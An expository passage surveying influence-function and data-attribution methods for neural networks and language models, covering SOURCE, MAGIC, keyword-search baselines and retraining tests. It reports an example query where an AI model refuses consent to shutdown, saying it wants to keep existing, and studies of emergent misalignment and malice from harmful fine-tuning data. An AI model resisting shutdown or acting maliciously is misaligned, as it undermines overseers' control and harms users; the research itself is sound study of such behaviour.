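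$$-\left(I-e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}\right)H_\ell^{-1}g_\ell.$$

Every later segment $m$ multiplies this by $e^{-\eta_m K_m H_m}$, which shrinks it most in directions of high curvature. For example, 100 steps at a curvature of 0.1 produce a response of 6.3 per unit of gradient. If the model then trains for another 100 steps on different data with the same curvature, the response falls to 2.3. SOURCE can therefore estimate how data from an early stage of training affect the final model, whereas influence functions have to treat both stages as one data set.

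With a single segment, SOURCE's formula closely resembles damped influence with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. Damping usually has to be tuned, but here the step size and number of steps determine it. For 100 steps of size 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.1. Along a direction of curvature 0.001, the exact inverse is 1,000, while SOURCE uses 9.95 and the damped inverse is 9.90. At a curvature of 0.1, the two differ more, with SOURCE using 6.3 and the damped inverse equal to 5.

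MAGIC avoids all of these approximations by running the backward recursion through every step, including the internal state of optimisers such as Adam. Storing every state of a long run would take too much space, so MAGIC uses the REPLAY algorithm. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY keeps only about $\log T$ states at a time and recomputes the others as needed, which takes on the order of $T\log T$ steps in total.

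| Method | What it needs from the run | Computation | Score | Influence functions, same test |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints and step sizes | Gradients of the query and all training examples at each checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints, step sizes and optimiser settings | About six times as much as EK-FAC influence | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| MAGIC | The whole run in repeatable form, with about $\log T$ states in memory | Three to five times the original training for each query | 0.96 | at most 0.25 |

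The scores are linear datamodeling scores, but the last row is not comparable with the others. Bae and colleagues tested TracIn and SOURCE on clothing images, removing half of the data and averaging the retrained models over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of CIFAR-10 and kept every random choice fixed. MAGIC differentiates through that exact run, while EK-FAC and TRAK, the two methods they compared it with, do not account for the order of the data. Some of MAGIC's lead therefore comes from testing predictions of one fixed run instead of an average over seeds.

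In the clothing experiment, Bae and colleagues also tried Hydra, a method that follows every training step but sets the Hessian in the recursion to zero. Hydra scored 0.16, well below the 0.30 of influence functions, so on this task accurate curvature mattered more than following every step. Averaging influence estimates over ten trained models raised the score of influence functions to 0.45, almost the score of SOURCE on a single run. Averaging also improved SOURCE, to 0.53.

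The training path matters more when training stops early. On networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted labels, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE outperformed influence functions even in linear models, but its advantage shrank as training went on. Its weak point is the assumption that average gradients and curvature stay constant within each segment of training. Bae and colleagues warn that both may change drastically during the pre-training of a large transformer, which would require more segments and more computation.

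MAGIC's predictions were accurate in size as well as in order. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97 with 1% of the data removed, while the other methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, because the estimate is linear. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured this again and found an average score over ten runs on CIFAR-10 of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on short stories, the score stayed above 0.99 at both levels. A first derivative can therefore give near-perfect predictions in a deep network, at least for fine-tuning and small removals, which suggests that much of the error in other methods comes from computing the derivative inaccurately.

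MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures fail this condition, and that finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple fix is to start the calculation from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but this ignores any influence the data had during those steps.

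### Many queries from a few passes

On CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes per query on a single GPU, so 1,000 queries would take more than ten days. EK-FAC and TRAK take much longer for the first query, but additional queries add little time. Sindlinger and colleagues left both MAGIC and SOURCE out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

Chen and colleagues use the linearity of differentiation to reduce the number of backward passes. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. A forward pass then measures how strongly each query's scores overlap with that result. After a limited number of these pairs of passes, the method approximates every query's scores as a combination of the weighted sums it has computed.

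The paper proposes two ways to choose the weighted sums. MAGE looks for the combinations with the largest gradients, which keeps the total error in the scores low. SPELL first rescales the queries so that those with small influence scores count as much as the others. With 100 passes for 500 queries on CIFAR-10, MAGE had a lower relative error than SPELL (0.16 against 0.78), but SPELL had a better linear datamodeling score (0.45 against 0.34). The rankings differ because a few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, while the linear datamodeling score gives every query equal weight.

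A separate pass for each of the 500 queries gave 0.91, so using a fifth of the passes halved the accuracy. On the short stories, SPELL scored 0.55 with 100 passes, also a little over half of MAGIC's score with 500.

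## Influence estimates in language models

Large language models are very different from the models on which influence estimates have matched the results of retraining. Developers usually stop training them before the loss reaches a minimum. Training often uses each text only once, so a text's effect may depend on when it was used, which the influence formula doesn't account for. The training data can contain billions of texts, and computing a gradient for every one takes about as much computation as the original training. The usual check, retraining without a text, takes too much computation to be practical for the largest models.

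A single pass over the data may help in one respect. Unlike the image networks that had memorised their wrong labels, a language model should still have a sizeable loss on most texts afterwards, so the gradients on those texts remain informative.

The choice of downstream objective is also much wider for a language model than for an image classifier, where the obvious quantity to measure is the loss on a test image. With a language model, one could measure the probability of a whole answer, the preference for a true answer over a false one, or a general tendency such as flattery. Each choice can produce a different list of influential texts.

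### The first estimates at scale

Until 2023, the largest model researchers had applied influence functions to was an image transformer with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion, and the objective was the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. A positive influence here means that giving a text more weight in training makes the completion more likely.

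Many of the completions came from a fine-tuned AI assistant larger than any of the four models. The estimates can therefore show which texts made such a reply possible after pretraining, but not why the assistant produced it.

To save computation, the researchers first tried a keyword filter, keeping only the 10,000 texts that shared the most relevant words with the query. This filter would miss influential texts that express the same idea in mostly different words, so they also searched at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They estimated that about 5 million would usually be enough to find ten passages as influential as the filter's top ten. The search still covered only a fraction of the training data and probably missed some more influential passages.

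"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checks its estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of retraining. The check used five queries on the 810-million-parameter model and approximated the PBRF with many optimisation steps. EK-FAC and LiSSA both matched the PBRF better than the dot product of the gradients did. The check did not cover the 52-billion-parameter model, and the paper leaves open how well the PBRF captures the training effects of interest.

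### Abstraction, concentration and word order

The most influential training passages differed with model size. In one query, a user asks an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it wants to go on existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks why its crew must leave, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared few words with the query but had a related theme.

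Grosse and colleagues found the same trend in programming, mathematics and role-play. In larger models, training examples in one language also had more influence on behaviour in another. On average, influence was spread fairly evenly over the layers, but the more abstract connections were in the middle layers. Estimates are often restricted to the last layer to save computation, and could therefore miss these connections.

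The evidence for abstraction comes mainly from people reading the top of each list. The researchers usually left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether the influence was real or an error in the method. The omission makes the published examples look more sensible than the raw rankings. The comparison between model sizes is still informative because the method and queries were the same.

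In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But no passage scored above 1 for any of eight queries examined on the largest model, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the completion's probability by about 10%. Learning a long completion requires a far greater increase, so the researchers concluded that many passages contribute to it. They also found that descriptions of similar behaviour had the most influence on role-play, which suggests that the model was imitating rather than planning.

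Word order affected the influence estimates more than the researchers expected. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and its influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed. For example, one prompt begins "The first President of the United States was", and the completion is George Washington. A passage that names Washington before the office should then have little influence, although it states the same fact. The estimates may describe the models correctly, since the models learn to predict each word from the words before it, but only retraining with such passages could rule out a fault in the estimates.

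### Keyword search finds facts better

Influence estimates seem easier to test on facts, because we can check whether a retrieved text states the fact. The standard baseline is BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information from the language model.

Influence methods have done surprisingly badly at finding texts that state a given fact. Sindlinger and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that Chang and colleagues found TrackStar worse than BM25 at this task. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Texts supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For reasoning, they concluded that models draw on procedural knowledge, which comes from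 texts that show how to do something but need not contain the answer.

A similar defence is possible for facts. A model may learn that Paris is in France from thousands of texts that mention French things near the word "Paris", few of which state the fact. In that case, BM25 is better at finding texts that state the fact, but not necessarily those the model learned it from.

A 2022 experiment limits this defence. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, so the new texts were the likely source of its knowledge of those facts. BM25 still found those texts better than TracIn did. But TracIn compares gradients without the inverse Hessian, so the result is weaker evidence against influence functions than against TracIn.

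### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues aimed to establish which texts a model had learned from before testing whether influence scores could identify them. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which they could detect it. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, using the same initial parameters but different data orders.

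The queries were pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers kept the queries that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, since removing the sentences had apparently caused the failure. They then ranked millions of training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

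The models were of the GPT-2 type, with 125 or 356 million parameters, and read between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens in a single pass. There were four grammatical properties:

- quantifiers after *there* ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- words such as *anymore* that need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore")
- the order of words after *which* ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
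- reflexive pronouns, as in the example of the boy

For facts, the researchers used a set of 7,731 relations between two names, such as a capital and its country. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. A model had to choose the right answer to three differently worded versions of the question.

The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and for one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. "Lost" counts the queries that only the full model passed, and "gained" counts those that only the filtered model passed. The last column gives the share of the best influence method's top-ten sentences that have the property.

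| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Lost | Gained | Top ten with property |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantifiers after *there* | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| *Anymore* and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Word order after *which* | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, open text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
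| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

Even the lowest figure is far above chance, because sentences that mention both names in a given fact are extremely rare. K-FAC was the most consistent method, leading on grammar and coming close to TrackStar on facts. Gradient similarity reached 77% on quantifiers but only 12% on reflexive pronouns, and TrackStar reached 15% on word order after *which*.

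BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, because the pronoun distinguishes the two sentences of a pair. It equalled the best influence method on word order after *which* and did worse on the rest, including facts. It did worse on facts partly because of how the test subtracts scores. The correct and wrong sentences differ only in the answer, so the subtraction cancels the other name and BM25 ranks texts by the answer alone. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked texts by the correct sentence only.

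### Did the method fail, or did the model learn indirectly?

If few of the top-ten sentences have the property, the influence scores may have missed the sentences that mattered, or the model may have learned much of the behaviour from sentences without the property.

Training the filtered model shows that the removed sentences were necessary for the model to pass a query, but other sentences may have been necessary too. To prefer "himself" after "the boy", a model must learn how reflexive pronouns work and that *boy* goes with *he* and *his*. It can learn the second part from a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-ranked sentences without a grammatical property contained related evidence of this kind.

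For facts, the researchers examined the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each query on the Wikipedia model. Only 19% contained both names, while 66% contained just one. The sentences with one name may really have influenced the model, since single names are far more common and a model can learn from them which answers are likely. But 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute these to a step that scales every gradient to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight. The fragments' high rankings are therefore a fault of the scoring and do not show how the model learned.

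Another difficulty is that many of the lost facts may not have depended on the removed sentences. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts but also gained 158, and removing the sentences that state a fact should not teach the model that fact. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can eliminate a tempting wrong choice for another question. Differences between training runs probably contribute too, since they trained each model only once. If such side effects cause about as many losses as gains, then about 60% of the lost facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and a perfect method would not necessarily rank those sentences first. The share of top-ten sentences with the property is indeed highest where gains are rare and lowest where they are common, although six cases are too few to be sure of the pattern.

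Imperfect labels also affect the scores. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for word order after *which* found only 62% of the relevant sentences, and only 62% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Some sentences counted as misses may therefore be relevant.

There is still some evidence of a real weakness in the scores. If they reflect what the model learned, the top-ranked sentences should have the property more often for the selected queries than for the others. This was true in nearly every comparison, but the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and word order after *which*. The scores for those two may depend more on the wording of the query than on what the model learned from the removed sentences. Removing the top-ranked sentences that lack the property and retraining the model would test more directly whether those sentences matter.

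### Choosing what to measure

Subtracting the influence on a wrong answer changes the question from "what makes this sentence likely?" to "what makes it more likely than the alternative?" Influence is linear in the gradient of the objective, so for two objectives $f_+$ and $f_-$,

$$\mathcal I_{f_+-f_-}(z)=\mathcal I_{f_+}(z)-\mathcal I_{f_-}(z).$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sentences have in common. Suppose each gradient, after rescaling by the curvature, has one component for subject matter and one for grammar. The correct sentence has gradient $(5,1)$ and the wrong one has $(5,-1)$. A training text on the same subject has $(1,0)$, and a text that uses the right grammar has $(0,2)$. If we score the texts by their dot product with the correct sentence's gradient, the first gets 5 and the second gets 2. If we use the difference between the two sentences' gradients, $(0,2)$,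 they get 0 and 4, so the text with the right grammar ranks first.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like *anymore*. For the other two constructions and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings. They scaled each gradient to length one before taking the difference, so the result only approximates the influence on the difference in log-probability. The contrast requires knowing both the right answer and a suitable wrong one, which is often impossible when investigating an unexpected reply.

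A single contrast may still contain irrelevant features. To represent a concept such as giraffes, Dixon and colleagues use many prompts, each with one completion that contains the concept and one that does not. For example, a prompt about something tall outside a window might continue with a giraffe or a cloud. For each prompt, they divide each completion's log-probability by its length, take the difference between the two, and compute the gradient of that difference. They then scale the gradients to unit norm and average them, which should emphasize what the examples share over the wording of any one of them.

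Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the probability of an answer with a measurement inside the network. The activations of a layer are the numbers it computes for an input, and researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. If $v$ is such a direction and $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ the activations at layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$, the objective is

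$$f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a_\ell(x,\theta).$$

A training text with positive influence strengthens the trait on that input. Kowal and colleagues compute this influence with EK-FAC, so it is a full influence function with a different objective and takes about as long to compute as the ordinary one.

One test answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence estimates pointed to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept-based objective pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one example, but it shows that influence on the loss of a long answer can reflect incidental details. The concept-based objective, however, can trace a trait only as well as the chosen direction represents it.

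### Removing the selected data and training again

Retraining gives the most direct test of whether texts with high influence scores affect a model's behaviour. Most of the recent tests remove whole groups of texts. The studies below use several kinds of score, and only some are influence functions in the sense used so far.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate influence in reverse. They take a text that the model has generated, train one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely, and measure how much each training text's loss differs between the two copies. Each update multiplies the generated text's gradient $\nabla f$ by the inverse of a diagonal Fisher matrix $F$, computed from the actual training text. For small updates, the score of a training text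 $z$ is therefore proportional to

$$\left|\nabla L(z)^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla f\right|.$$

This is the size of an influence estimate that uses a very simple curvature matrix. The method needs no gradients of training texts, but taking the absolute value removes the information about whether a text is helpful or harmful.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small GPT-2-type model on literary texts, then retrained it without the 20, 50 or 100 passages with the highest estimated influence on each of four generated texts. The loss on the generated texts rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a search based on text similarity. However, the experiment tested only four generated texts. The training passages also overlapped by half, so most of a removed passage's text could remain in adjacent passages, which would have given an advantage to a method that picked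 adjacent passages.

They also used a test that needs less computation, which takes one training step on the selected passages and measures how much the generated text's probability changes. On Wikipedia text, the ten passages chosen by TrackStar changed it by 8.9% on average, compared with 8.8% for random passages, 57% for BM25 and 78% for their own method. A single step has more effect if the passages have large gradients, and TrackStar ignores gradient size by design. Its low figure therefore shows that its rankings are a poor guide to the effect of such a step, but not that they are useless.

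### Tests on emergent misalignment

Fine-tuned models are easier to retrain, and several tests of influence estimates on them concern emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also behaves harmfully in unrelated situations. If some examples contribute more to this behaviour than others, removing them should reduce it.

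Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four data sets, each half harmless and half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked, retrained the models, and had another language model rate their answers for traits such as malice. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. In some cases, training on only the top 10% to 20% produced a more malicious model than training on everything. For insecure code, training on all the data produced a malice score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset produced a score roughly ten times as high.

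Both ordinary influence functions and the concept-based version used EK-FAC, and the concept-based version worked better on all four data sets. The comparison somewhat favours the concept-based version, though, because the direction for malice already summarises the trait the judge assessed, while ordinary influence started from one to five test answers.

The study also included two scores that need much less computation and use neither gradients nor an inverse Hessian. One measures how strongly the model's activations on a training text point in the direction of the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time needed to fit the curvature. This score worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on data with mathematical errors.

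This low-compute score also did best on a real collection of conversations used to train assistants. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the score ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. These changes in malice are small on a 100-point scale, but the simple filter prevented most of the increase.

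Separating harmful examples from harmless ones is fairly easy. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used only harmful examples, 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Their objective was also a contrast. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from the misaligned model, had another model rate them, and weighted each answer by how far its rating was from the average for that question. They then retrained with 12 combinations of initial parameters and data order for each selection of training examples.

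The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Selecting examples with a classifier trained to recognise harmful text had much less effect, so influence measured more than how harmful an example looks.

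The researchers also divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time. Misalignment generally rose with influence. The top group gave a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom group about 20 points below it. This supports the ranking more strongly than a test of the extremes alone would, but it doesn't test whether the predicted effect sizes were accurate.

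Part of the difference may come from how well models learn the narrow task from an example. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often on the original subject, in just under 80% of cases instead of 95%. The researchers found no simple property that explained the rankings. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence.

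The inverse Hessian contributed little here. Paulo and colleagues repeated the tests with the cosine similarity of gradients, which doesn't use the inverse Hessian, and EK-FAC was only slightly better. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, and the objective already contrasted good answers with bad ones. Either feature could reduce the need for the inverse-Hessian correction, but the experiments did not test this.

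They compared ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families using only gradient similarity. For all of them, removing the most influential fifth of the training examples left a less misaligned model than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples often differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two subjects it was sometimes negative. Between training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85, far higher than the near-zero correlations K and Søgaard found for small image networks trained from scratch.

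Retraining confirmed the disagreement between models' scores. When Paulo and colleagues filtered one model's training data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than when they used the first model's own scores. An engineer could save computation by scoring data with a small model and then training a large one, but would lose some of the benefit. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes than models from a different family.
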